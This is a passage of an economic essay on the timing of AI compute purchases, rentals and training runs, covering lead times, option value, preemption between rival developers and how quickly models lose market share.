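Cloud providers don't normally offer tens of thousands of chips for a day. According to Epoch AI, customers in 2025 could often rent hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months. Amazon at first let customers reserve 512 GPUs for up to two weeks, and Google let them reserve up to 1,024 of its own chips.

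Suppose a group can rent at most 1,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour each. With $1 million, it can rent them all for nearly 18 days, so it should start about that long before its deadline, or a little earlier to allow for breakdowns. With about $15 million, it can rent them all for 8.6 months, and its best starting date is the same as a buyer's. More money would help only if the group could get more chips.

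A project may not be able to rent even 1,000 chips when it wants them. In August 2026, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, told investors that its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out". In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer added that several customers wanted each chip it brought into service. University researchers also have to wait for shared clusters. One told Khandelwal and colleagues that waiting times were "a lot longer during deadlines", as happens when many researchers leave training until the end.

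Short rentals can also be expensive. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, used company disclosures to compare the yearly price of a megawatt of AI computing capacity:

| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | about $40 million |
| 3 years | more than $20 million |
| 5 years or more | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |

On these figures, a short contract costs 2.1 to 4.1 times as much per year as a five-year one. At the 2025 rates, between six and a half and twelve months of progress would make up the difference. The comparison is rough, because the contracts cover different chips and customers and the providers don't all measure megawatts the same way. A five-year contract also saves money only if the customer has five years of work.

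The shortage eased in November, so a group with a December deadline might well have found chips at a reasonable price, but it could not have counted on that in August.

### Paying for part of a chip's life

A buyer can also benefit from a short, late run if it has other work for its chips. An H100 that costs $30,000 and lasts five years costs $500 a month, ignoring electricity and interest. With $3 million, a developer that buys chips for one run gets 100 of them and uses them for 8.6 months, or 860 chip-months. If it charges the run only for the months it uses, the same $3 million covers 6,000 chip-months, enough for 1,000 chips for six months or 6,000 chips for one month.

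The number of chip-months no longer depends on the length of the run, so the developer should start as late as the size of its cluster allows, just like a renter. If it already owns the chips, waiting improves only its methods, but training entirely in the last month before the deadline still gives about twice as much effective compute as starting 8.6 months before it.

This works only if other projects use the chips in the meantime. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, starting earlier costs almost nothing extra. Large developers usually have plenty of other work for them. Epoch AI compared three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up less than half of each company's research and development spending on compute.

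The right monthly charge depends on how long a chip stays useful, which investors dispute. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of exaggerating their profits by assuming that chips last five or six years. If an H100 lasted only two years, it would cost $1,250 a month, and the $3 million would cover 2,400 chip-months.

Rental contracts suggest chips last longer than that. CoreWeave has rented out A100s, a design from 2020, on a contract that runs into 2029. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the company rented out a batch of H100s again at 95% of the original price as soon as their first contract expired.

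CoreWeave has an interest in showing that old chips keep their value, and it signed the A100 contract during a shortage. It also told investors that only a very limited part of its fleet was coming up for renewal, so there are few contracts to judge by. The chips themselves may also be newer than the A100 design. Still, a customer that agrees to pay for A100s until 2029 presumably expects to use them, so a two-year life looks much too short.

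However, a buyer may not be able to sell its chips after the run. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *The Second Contract* that installed racks rarely move, and that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them to sell their GPU servers. To recover the rest of the cost, a buyer usually needs more work of its own or customers who will rent the chips where they are.

### Ordering years ahead

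A developer that needs more chips than it can rent has to buy them, and beyond a certain size it also needs new buildings and power plants. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long each would take:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
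| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to a project's lead time, though it considers about four months plausible. It expects longer lead times to slow the growth of compute. Individual projects vary a great deal. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, while Meta's much larger Hyperion will take four or five years.

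The chips may also arrive before the developer can use them. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes claims that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some sites were not ready and had no electricity for them.

When hardware has a long lead time, the developer makes its main timing decision when it places the order, not when it starts training. Suppose it wants the best model it can have by a set date, and its chips and data center take two years to get ready. This fixed wait doesn't change the best length for the training run, so training should still start 8.6 months before the deadline. But the developer has to place its order nearly 33 months before the deadline.

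If it must also choose its chips at that point, it misses two years of hardware progress and gets only about 55% as much performance per dollar as it could have had. It can avoid most of this loss by ordering the building first. Chips alone take about six months to arrive, so it can put off choosing them until about 15 months before the deadline.

A long delivery time can also make deliberate waiting unnecessary. The best plan for the job that would take 24 months with today's chips and methods was to wait 8.8 months before starting. But if the hardware takes a year to arrive, the developer should order it immediately. By the time it arrives, better methods will have cut the run to eight months, even on chips of today's design, so the developer will finish in month 20. Ordering later to get better chips would delay the finish.

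Once the chips arrive, waiting gets expensive. At $500 a month each, 10,000 idle H100s cost $5 million a month.

### A university group

Most university groups train on a much smaller scale. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. The typical researcher could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, so they couldn't have rented a large cluster at the last moment even if one had been available.

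A group that expects to run experiments for years has good reason to own its hardware. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy in 2024, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Excluding electricity and staff, buying was cheaper if the group would otherwise have rented at that rate for more than about 31% of the five years.

*$100K or 100 Days* compares two ways of training Pythia-1B. A machine with four H100s cost about $130,000 and would take eight days. A desktop with two RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards cost about $4,000 and would take 108 days. If a group keeps each machine busy for five years, the run accounts for about $570 of the H100 machine's price and about $240 of the desktop's. A group that can wait 100 days longer can therefore train the model for less than half as much.

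Both runs are short enough to start immediately. Khandelwal and colleagues kept the original training recipe, so a group that waited would gain only from better hardware. If hardware improves by 49% a year, waiting is worthwhile only for jobs longer than 30 months. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters would take 34 months on the two RTX 3090s, and the best possible wait would bring the finish forward by only about a week. Two A100s could train it in five months.

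Groups can gain far more by choosing good settings for their training runs. For each combination of model and hardware, Khandelwal and colleagues spent a few hours testing different ways to save memory and speed up the calculation. On average, the best settings made training 4.3 times as fast as the standard ones did. Hardware would take more than three and a half years to improve that much at 49% a year.

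Renting can still make sense for a single experiment. At the September 2026 price of $3.28 per GPU per hour, renting four H100s for eight days would have cost about $2,500. A group that had that much to spend on cloud computing and no further use for a four-GPU machine would have had no reason to buy one.

### Chinese developers

A Chinese developer that can afford Nvidia chips may still be unable to get them. It can rent them in data centers abroad or buy versions that comply with US export rules, but Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that both were running short by November. Nvidia had imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners, and the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. Under these conditions, worldwide improvements in price-performance are a poor guide to what the developer would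 gain by waiting.

A developer can also wait for better chips from a Chinese manufacturer such as Huawei. Suppose it already has Nvidia chips that would take 24 months to finish a job with today's methods. If it waits for better methods, it can finish on those chips after 19.5 months, as in the earlier example. If it can get a domestic cluster twice as fast in a year, the run would take four months with the better methods available by then and end in month 16.

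That advantage depends on the domestic chips arriving on time. If they came six months late, the developer would finish after month 20, later than if it had used its Nvidia chips. Even if they arrive on time, the developer may lose time because its engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia hardware and deal with unfamiliar faults.

The developer could also use domestic chips for inference first and keep its Nvidia chips for training. A faulty chip can stop an entire training run, but during inference it usually interrupts only the requests it is handling, so the developer can test the new hardware's reliability with much less risk.

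## Uncertainty and the value of deciding later

A developer that orders a data center two years ahead doesn't know what chips will cost by then or how many customers will want its model. If the order is hard to reverse, the developer may do better to wait until it knows more, even if chips and methods don't improve in the meantime. Option value is the economic term for the gain from keeping such a decision open.

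### One project, two outcomes

Suppose a project costs $100 million and will be worth either $180 million or $60 million, with equal chance. The developer will find out which in a year, after seeing how well similar products sell. Once it spends the money, it can't get it back.

If the developer starts now, it gains an average of (180 + 60)/2 − 100, or $20 million. If it waits a year, it invests only in the good case, which happens half the time, and gains $80 million. The average gain from waiting is therefore $40 million a year from now, which at a discount rate of 10% is worth 40/1.1, or about $36 million, today.

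Starting now makes money on average, but waiting is worth $16 million more. Waiting avoids a $40 million loss in the bad case, which saves $20 million on average. It also delays the profit in the good case by a year, which costs less than $4 million.

Waiting is worth more when the gap between the two outcomes is wider. If the project could return 200 or 40 instead, starting now would still be worth 20, but waiting would be worth 45. If it could return 140 or 100, the developer would have no loss to avoid, so waiting would be worth only 18 and the developer should start at once.

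So far the example assumes that the project is worth as much a year later, which is unlikely if rivals take customers in the meantime. If the delay cuts the good return by a fifth, from 180 to 144, waiting is worth 20, the same as starting now. If the delay cuts the return further, the developer should start now.

Compute may also cost more in the good case, because the same demand that makes the project worth $180 million leads other developers to want chips too. If the whole cost is compute and its price rises by 36% in the good case, waiting is again worth only $20 million. H100 rental prices rose by about that much between October 2025 and March 2026, so a developer that waited to be sure of demand could have lost everything it gained from the extra information.

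Waiting has option value only if a firm can't recover what it spends and can delay spending it. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) considers both conditions typical of most investment. In an AI project, the first condition usually applies much more to buying or leasing hardware than to the training run. Suppose a developer owns its chips and has a job that would take 24 months with today's methods. In six months it will learn whether a new method, which has an even chance of working, can cut the job to eight months. If the developer waits, it finishes in month 14 if the method works and month 30 if it doesn't. If it starts now and restarts only if the method works, it finishes in month 14 or month 24. Starting now is never worse, as long as the chips would otherwise sit idle. A developer that rents its chips would risk six months' rent on work it might throw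 away.

### How large the margin should be

In practice, a project's value keeps changing, and the developer can invest at any time. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved this problem for a project whose value V drifts unpredictably, much as a share price does, and whose cost F is fixed. The firm should invest once V/F reaches ε/(ε − 1), where ε is the positive solution of

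½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r

Here σ is the volatility, roughly how far the value moves up or down in a typical year, α is the value's expected growth rate, and r is the discount rate. The usual rule, to invest whenever V exceeds F, is right only if there is no uncertainty or if the value is falling extremely fast. McDonald and Siegel found that for ordinary inputs a firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made this approach standard in their 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*.

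McDonald and Siegel also considered a project that can suddenly become worthless, for example because another company brings out a better or cheaper version. Their formula adds the yearly rate of that event to r, so the firm behaves as if it were more impatient. The table applies their formula with a discount rate of 10% and no expected growth. The last column adds a risk of about 40% a year that the project becomes worthless.

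| Volatility of the project's value | Value needed, as a multiple of cost | Value needed if the project may become worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 1.93 | 1.31 |
| 40% | 2.38 | 1.44 |
| 60% | 3.52 | 1.72 |

AI developers face both kinds of uncertainty. Volatile demand for their products is a reason to insist on a large margin, but the risk that a rival's release will wipe out the value of an unfinished model is a reason to accept a smaller margin. So more risk isn't always a reason to wait longer. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda reach a similar conclusion in *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events* for cases where the date of an unfavourable event is unknown.

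If the cost is uncertain too, the margin depends on how much the ratio of value to cost, V/F, varies. When chip prices rise and fall with demand for AI, that ratio varies less than if the two were unrelated, so the developer needs a smaller margin. Nobody can look up the volatility of an unreleased model's value, so the formula is more useful for seeing whether a change favors starting or waiting than for setting an exact threshold.

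### When the next improvement has no fixed date

The timing formulas assume that hardware and methods improve at a steady, known rate. Economists have also studied buyers who expect something better but don't know when it will come.

In Balcer and Lippman's *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (1984), a firm buys the best technology available once its own equipment has fallen far enough behind. The firm revises its expectations as time passes without a new advance, and it may buy something it earlier turned down. A developer that skipped a chip because it expected a successor within months could reasonably buy the old chip if the successor failed to appear. But if the supplier releases chips on a regular schedule, a long gap suggests that the next one is close, which can be a reason to keep waiting.

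An announcement alone can delay a purchase, according to the survey *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002). *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found evidence that real buyers take expected improvements into account.

Such delays can be long. The basic oxygen furnace, a breakthrough in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but according to Hoppe, no major American steel producer used it until 1964. By 1980 the furnace accounted for 80% of the country's steel capacity. One explanation in Hoppe's survey is that firms were waiting for the technology to mature, though the 15-year delay could also have been a mistake.

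Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, treated both the date and the size of each improvement as uncertain. They found that a firm that can switch only once should wait longer than a simple comparison of costs and returns would suggest. With an error in their argument corrected, option value is also a reason for a firm that can switch several times to delay its earlier purchases. This matters for AI developers, who buy new chips every few years. The original paper had concluded that such a firm should use the simple comparison for every switch except the last. Ulrich Doraszelski found the error in 2001, as Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos (2015) recount in *Investment in Technological Innovations under Rivalry and Uncertainty*.

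*Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) gives a reason to buy early. In its model, a firm that adopts today's technology learns from it and gets more out of the next one, so it may buy now even though it expects a better one later. Depending on the circumstances, the best strategy is to buy every generation, to skip one and buy the next, to buy an early one and keep it, or to wait for a new generation and then buy the old one.

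Waiting to buy the old generation of chips usually makes sense because it gets cheaper. This didn't work with H100s in 2026, because their rental prices rose after the newer Blackwell chips came into use.

### Paying to find out

By waiting, a developer learns what chips will cost next year, but much less about whether its own training run will work, as Meta's engineers discovered with OPT. Pindyck separates these two kinds of uncertainty in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, using the example of the nuclear power plants that American utilities were building in the 1980s. Prices of labour and materials change whether or not a firm builds anything, but the firm learns how much time, effort and material the job will take only as the work goes on.

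That second kind of uncertainty can justify starting a project that would lose money on average if it were always finished. Suppose a model will be worth $100 million and will cost either $60 million or $160 million to develop, with equal chance. The average cost is $110 million, so a developer that had to commit to the whole project should refuse. But if the first $10 million of work reveals the full cost, the developer can stop there if that cost is $160 million. It then has an equal chance of gaining $40 million or losing $10 million, for an average gain of $15 million.

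A small trial can provide information sooner, even if that information would arrive anyway. In the first example, suppose that entering the market a year late costs 30% of the good return. Starting now is then worth $20 million, and waiting a year is worth only about $12 million. If a $5 million trial could settle the question in three months, and the loss from delay grows at a steady rate, running the trial first would be worth about $27 million.

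A September 2026 paper turns this into a general model. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers a company that wants to use AI, rather than one that develops it, and gives it three choices:

- It can deploy AI fully now. It pays the full cost and earns money at once, but its system captures only a fraction of later improvements in AI.
- It can wait a year, see how good AI has become, and then deploy if that is profitable.
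- It can run a pilot. This earns nothing, but it teaches the company how to use AI before it makes the same decision a year later.

The yearly surplus from a deployed system is k × m, where k is the company's skill in using AI and m is the quality of the AI, set at 1 today. In the baseline example, skill starts at 0.8, full deployment costs 2, and a pilot costs 0.12 and raises skill by 0.4. These are some of the results:

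| Expected quality of AI next year | Share of the improvement that a system deployed now captures | Value of deploying now | Value of a pilot | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Expecting faster progress can make a company less willing to commit. If it expects AI to reach 1.8, it should deploy now if its system would capture at least 48% of the improvement. If it expects 2.4, the threshold rises to 73%, because the faster progress adds more value to the pilot than to deployment.

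Tewari's numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and they favour pilots. A pilot costs 6% as much as full deployment but adds twice as much skill, although Tewari acknowledges that real deployment may teach a company more. If the pilot in the first row added only 0.2 to skill, the same as full deployment, its value would fall to about −0.04 and waiting would be the best choice. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software and may have a financial interest in the subject.

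A developer can still use the paper's test for a good pilot, which is whether it teaches something that will remain true when the technology changes. A small training run can expose faults in a data pipeline that would also spoil a large one. It may reveal little about a method whose benefits appear only at scale, as Kaplan's training recipe showed. The developer also needs to decide beforehand what result would make it stop, or it may keep paying for trials without ever committing.

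### Growing in tenfold steps

Investors can learn from each expansion of an AI company before funding the next. In 2025, Epoch AI expected them to increase spending roughly tenfold at a time, releasing products and looking at the returns before deciding whether to continue. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion in hardware, so building something a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, which few investors would risk on a forecast. In early 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

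Suppose a company hopes to own $100 billion worth of compute. If it spends $1 billion, then $10 billion, before committing to the rest, and demand turns out to be weak, it has lost at most $11 billion. But with Epoch AI's lead times, the three steps would take about five and a half years, plus the time needed to see how each set of products sells. Ordering everything at once would take about three years.

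A company can shorten the sequence by starting the cheap parts of the next step early. Epoch AI mentions applying for permits before the funding is in place. Reserving land would work the same way, since neither action commits the company to buying chips. Better predictions of a model's commercial value would also help, because investors would not have to wait for sales.

Tenfold steps in spending can come quickly when sales are strong. Anthropic's annualized spending on compute and infrastructure grew about ninetyfold, or nearly two such steps, between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026.

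Paying in stages has option value only if the company can still stop at a given stage at a reasonable cost. Anthropic's lenders are releasing the money for its Google chips in stages, but the company has already committed to the leases, so the staging does not by itself keep the decision open.

### Too much compute or too little

In 2026, some developers ordered too much compute and others too little. In December, The Information reported that some AI startups were quietly trying to get rid of rented servers they didn't need. In *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, McKay (2026) reports that one broker described a well-known startup that had begun reselling compute even though its main AI business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month.

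Other companies had too little computing capacity. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups that rent capacity from cloud companies and resell it. Some found it so hard to rent enough that they started buying chips, which committed them to hardware they had previously avoided owning.

A developer can order the right amount of capacity and still have some left over. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $1 for a year and brings in $3 if customers use it, and the developer can sublet it for 70 cents if they don't. Being a unit short costs the developer $2 in lost profit, while having a spare unit costs it 30 cents. It should keep adding to its order until the chance of needing the next unit has dropped to 0.3/(2 + 0.3), or 13%. With this rule, it will have spare capacity in about seven years out of eight.

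A business with thin margins should order far less. If the same unit brings in only $1.20, the business should stop ordering once the chance of needing the next unit falls to 60%, and it will run short more often than not. Companies that resell other people's compute may well have margins this thin, so it may be as reasonable for them to run short as it is for a large developer to have a surplus.

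These calculations depend on the sublet price, which tends to be low when a developer most needs to sublet, because weak demand leaves other companies with spare chips too. If the developer in the first case could get only 30 cents, it should stop adding to its order when the chance of needing the next unit falls to 26%.

Developers pay more per year for the flexibility of short rental contracts. On Cape Fear Advisors' figures, the total cost of a five-year contract would cover only 1.2 to 2.3 years of the same capacity on three- to six-month contracts. A developer confident it will use the capacity for two and a half years should therefore sign for five, even if the machines then sit idle, unless it expects short-term prices to fall a long way. A developer that might need the machines for only a year should choose short contracts.

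Some large customers have avoided long commitments. Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, and SpaceX offered them to new customers at about $5 an hour each, or 23% below the market rate. At that price the cluster would bring in about $2.2 billion a year, which gives a rough idea of how much a customer can save by being free to leave. The same clause would let SpaceX take its chips back in a shortage, when Anthropic would find them hardest to replace.

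McKay reports that Anthropic had recently taken over some of SpaceX's excess capacity, so it had not simply run out of uses for compute. He also notes that rental indices were fairly steady in early December, which suggests that some companies had the wrong amount of compute rather than that there was too much overall. But those indices mostly cover specialist cloud companies and could miss a surplus at the much larger general ones.

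A developer placing an order at that point had good reason to keep part of it flexible. JPMorgan had estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If demand grew more slowly than those shipments, the developer could add capacity later at a lower price, but it would regret not having ordered more if demand grew faster.

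## Competition between developers

If a developer delays committing to a plan, a rival may act first. The race in *Simulations* lets only one of two groups choose when to start, but letting both choose changes little. For a five-year job, each group should wait about 1.8 years, because that gives it the earliest possible finish whatever the other does.

Rivalry changes the best time to act if a developer can release sooner by paying more or by releasing something worse. The developer may then act earlier than would otherwise be best to stop a rival from acting first, which economists call preemption.

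### Firms that commit to a date

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) models two identical firms that learn of a cost-saving technology at the same time. Adopting it gets cheaper over time, but a firm that adopts alone makes large profits at the other's expense. Each firm has to commit to an adoption date at the outset and can't change it after seeing what the other does.

In Hoppe's account of the model, a firm earns Π₀ a year before anyone adopts and Π_L while it alone has adopted. Adopting at time T costs k(T), and r is the discount rate. The best date for the first firm satisfies

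Π_L − Π₀ = r × k(T) − k′(T)

The left side is the annual profit the firm gives up by waiting. The right side is what it saves each year by waiting, which is the interest on the cost plus the fall in the cost. The second firm makes the same comparison, but it gains less by adopting because it has to share the market.

Suppose an AI model would cost $1 billion to develop today, and this cost falls about fourfold a year (g = 1.40). A developer earns $600 million a year while it is the only one selling such a model. Once two developers sell one, each earns $200 million a year, and a developer without one earns nothing. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting saves 1.5 times the current cost per year, so a developer should release when this saving falls to the yearly profit it gives up by waiting. The first developer should release after about 8 months, when the cost is $400 million, and the second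 after about 17 months, when it is $133 million. If these profits last forever, then after development costs they are worth $1.78 billion in today's money to the first developer and $1.62 billion to the second.

In *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) found that identical firms adopt a technology one after another even when there are very many of them. Economists still assume fixed adoption dates in some settings. *Paying for Progress* (2026) assumes them for hospitals, which rules out preemption because no hospital can respond to what its rivals actually do.

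### Firms that can react

If the developers can change their plans, those dates are not stable. The developer due to go second could release just before month 8 and take first place. Its rival would then want to release slightly earlier still. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that, with two firms, this competition leads to the first adoption at the earliest time when the value of going first equals the value of following.

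In the example, the leader builds its model after little more than a month, when it still costs about $870 million. The leader has the market to itself for longer but pays more than twice as much as it would have in month 8. It ends up with $1.62 billion, exactly what the follower gets by waiting until month 17, so the threat of preemption eliminates the $165 million advantage of going first.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Hoppe's survey includes a study of American newspapers that were deciding whether to buy offset presses in the 1960s. If one of two local papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy the new press than it would have been with a competitor.

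Doubt about a rival's ability to innovate weakens the effect. Hendricks (1992) studied this doubt in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*. According to Hoppe, it slows the first adoption and lets the leader keep part of its advantage. Uncertain demand also gives firms a reason to wait, because waiting has option value, but Steg (2015) notes in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* that firms can destroy that value by trying to preempt each other.

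### When rivals hold back together

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms may adopt late if the gain from adopting first is small enough. Suppose each of the two developers in the example already earns $150 million a year from older products. A developer that releases the new model alone earns $400 million a year and leaves its rival with nothing, and if both release it, each earns $200 million. If they both wait about 29 months, each ends up with $1.87 billion. Either could get at most $1.82 billion by releasing before the other, so neither has a reason to do so. If the sole seller would earn $600 million a year, releasing first would be worth $1.89 billion, and they would no longer both wait.

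*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2015) gives a general test for whether competing firms will keep delaying. The delay ends once going first is worth more to a firm than anything it can still count on later. A newcomer with no older product to protect has much less reason to wait, so a delay between established developers may end when it enters the market.

A shared danger can also restrain rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction s of full speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the disaster risk is a constant λ per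 year whenever AI is ahead of safety research, both firms do better by keeping pace with that research when

λ ≥ (1 − s) × (α − β)

The right side is the extra profit growth from racing. If profits would grow by 30% a year in a race and by 15% at the pace of safety research, the firms gain from slowing down only when the risk exceeds about 15% a year. This threshold is very high for everyone else because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

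The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Slowing down is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their progress, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts.

In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to pace themselves in this way, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the idea. In the model, public statements like these could help in the middle range of risk, where the outcome depends on expectations. They would do less to stop a developer that thinks it can hide its progress.

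### Which assumptions fit AI developers

An AI developer that orders a data center two years ahead has largely fixed when its next big increase in compute will arrive, and rivals can often see the building going up. But it can still move a release by weeks, and rivals can't see how its training runs are going. Reinganum's assumption that firms commit to dates in advance therefore fits hardware better than releases. Fudenberg and Tirole's assumption that firms can respond to each other's moves fits releases better, although developers also face the uncertainty about rivals that Hendricks studied.

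The two-firm result also may not hold for AI, which has more than two leading developers. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the threat of preemption does not always equalize profits when more than two firms compete.

The least realistic assumption is that each firm adopts only once and then earns a steady profit forever. AI developers release new models several times a year. Riordan and Salant (1994) studied repeated adoption and found that if two firms compete on price, one of them makes every upgrade and competition eliminates its gains. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argue in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can make rivals give up, but that much depends on whether they can leapfrog the leader. AI developers clearly can, so a small lead doesn't drive the others out, and it doesn't last long either.

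### How quickly a model loses its market

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how long a model keeps its customers. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where companies that build AI applications buy access to models from nearly every major developer. They reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 by multiplying the amount of text each version processed by its list price. Most of the data came from archived web pages.

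The study then followed 62 model versions that were among the most capable tenth on sale when they came out. It measured losses from each version's fourth week on sale, to give customers time to adopt it. The typical version had lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue after 12 weeks, three quarters after 20 weeks, and 96% after a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share.

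Zhang and colleagues summarize this as a loss of 3.2 log points a year, with a range from 2.4 to 3.6. This means that the natural logarithm of a version's share falls by 3.2 a year, so the version keeps 4% of its share (e^(−3.2)) after a year and 45% (e^(−0.8)) after three months.

The figure describes a version's share of revenue, not its income in dollars. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so a version still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than at the start. Few developers can count on such growth. If the market had grown only as fast as the total revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the version's income would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

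How quickly a leading version loses its share of use also depends on what customers use it for. The share halves in nine weeks in programming and in 29 weeks in role-play, but in translation it does not fall in the first year. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a line of code. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with their own contracts to switch more slowly.

Across the leading versions, between a tenth and a third of the share that older models lost went to the same developer's newer models, so the developer did not lose it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost three quarters of its share within four weeks of its successor's release.

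### What three months of waiting costs

A developer with a fixed budget gets about 1.42 times as much effective compute if it waits three months, at the 2025 rates for hardware and methods. Over the same three months, several things shrink:

| Measure | Left after three months |
|---|---|
| A version's share of marketplace revenue | 45% |
| A version's revenue in dollars, if the market grows like OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue | 59% to 65% |
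| The market share of a developer that releases nothing new | 60% |
| A developer's lead in capability over other leading developers | 84% to 88% |

The 42% gain in compute from waiting can't be weighed directly against the 55% loss in market share, because compute is an input to a model, while market share depends on how the finished model compares with others. A developer that waits also releases a better model than it would have released earlier.

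Suppose a developer could release a model today. If it held the model back for three months, rivals would improve and the model would start with roughly half the share it could have had. If it instead started training three months later, it would get a better model, but rivals with growing budgets would improve faster. At the 2022 rate of growth in spending, their effective compute would grow 1.84-fold in that time, compared with 1.42-fold for the developer. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as in Amodei's illustration, the developer's gain would offset nearly 60% of the rivals' improvement. The delayed model would then start with about 70% to 75% of the share it could have had without the delay.

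If the developer's budget grew as fast as its rivals', the delayed model would start with the full share. The developer would still lose three months of sales from the new model, and its older models would lose customers in the meantime. These figures are rough because they combine growth rates from different years and attribute all of the lost share to rivals' extra compute. They suggest that a delay is expensive for a company with a fixed budget that sells coding tools, but may cost very little in the translation market.

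Frequent releases are worthwhile when each costs almost nothing, but every release has costs, such as testing and setting up the service. Zhang and colleagues model two equal developers that decide every month whether to release a new version, while the technology available to both keeps improving. If a release costs 0.4% of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases every two months when competing and every three months when cooperating to maximize their joint profit. If a release costs 4%, they release every eight months when competing and about every nine when cooperating.

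Competition thus brings each release forward by only about a month. In the earlier example, it brought the first release forward by nearly seven months, because the developer that went first had the market to itself for most of a year. Developers gain less from rushing when a rival can overtake them within weeks. However, the model has no stable pattern for release costs between 1% and 3%, so it can't predict how developers would behave in that range.

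The market data provide weak evidence that developers react to each other. Anthropic released eight of the 30 leading models that appeared up to May 2026, typically a week after a rival released one. Rivals released such models only about every five weeks, so Anthropic may have been timing its releases to answer them, though eight releases are too few to be sure.

### The case for following

A developer that starts later pays less to train the same model. At the 2025 rates, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $50 million in six months and $25 million in a year. The later developer can also use what others have published in the meantime.

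The developer that goes second also knows what is possible. In an economic model by Hoppe, nobody knows whether a new technology works until the first firm has adopted it. If we apply this to two developers with no older products, going second is better when the new AI model has less than about a 64% chance of success, because the leader pays whether or not the AI model works, while the follower pays only if it does. OpenAI took this sort of risk with its first reasoning model, and other developers could then invest in the same approach with more confidence.

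*Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) describes a market in which one firm enters early with a basic product while the other keeps improving its own, and the later firm earns more. Competition doesn't remove this advantage because, although a firm can always enter a little earlier to be first, it can't make its rival go first. Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube later found that when quality improves at no cost to the firms, this kind of market always becomes a race to be first. The advantage of going second appears when research is expensive enough, as it is in AI.

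Hoppe also cites a study of 50 product markets that found that almost half of the pioneers failed and later entrants did better on average. Among 112 new industrial products in France, however, followers did better the sooner they entered.

A follower in AI can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The follower still needs its own compute and engineers to turn those outputs into a good model.

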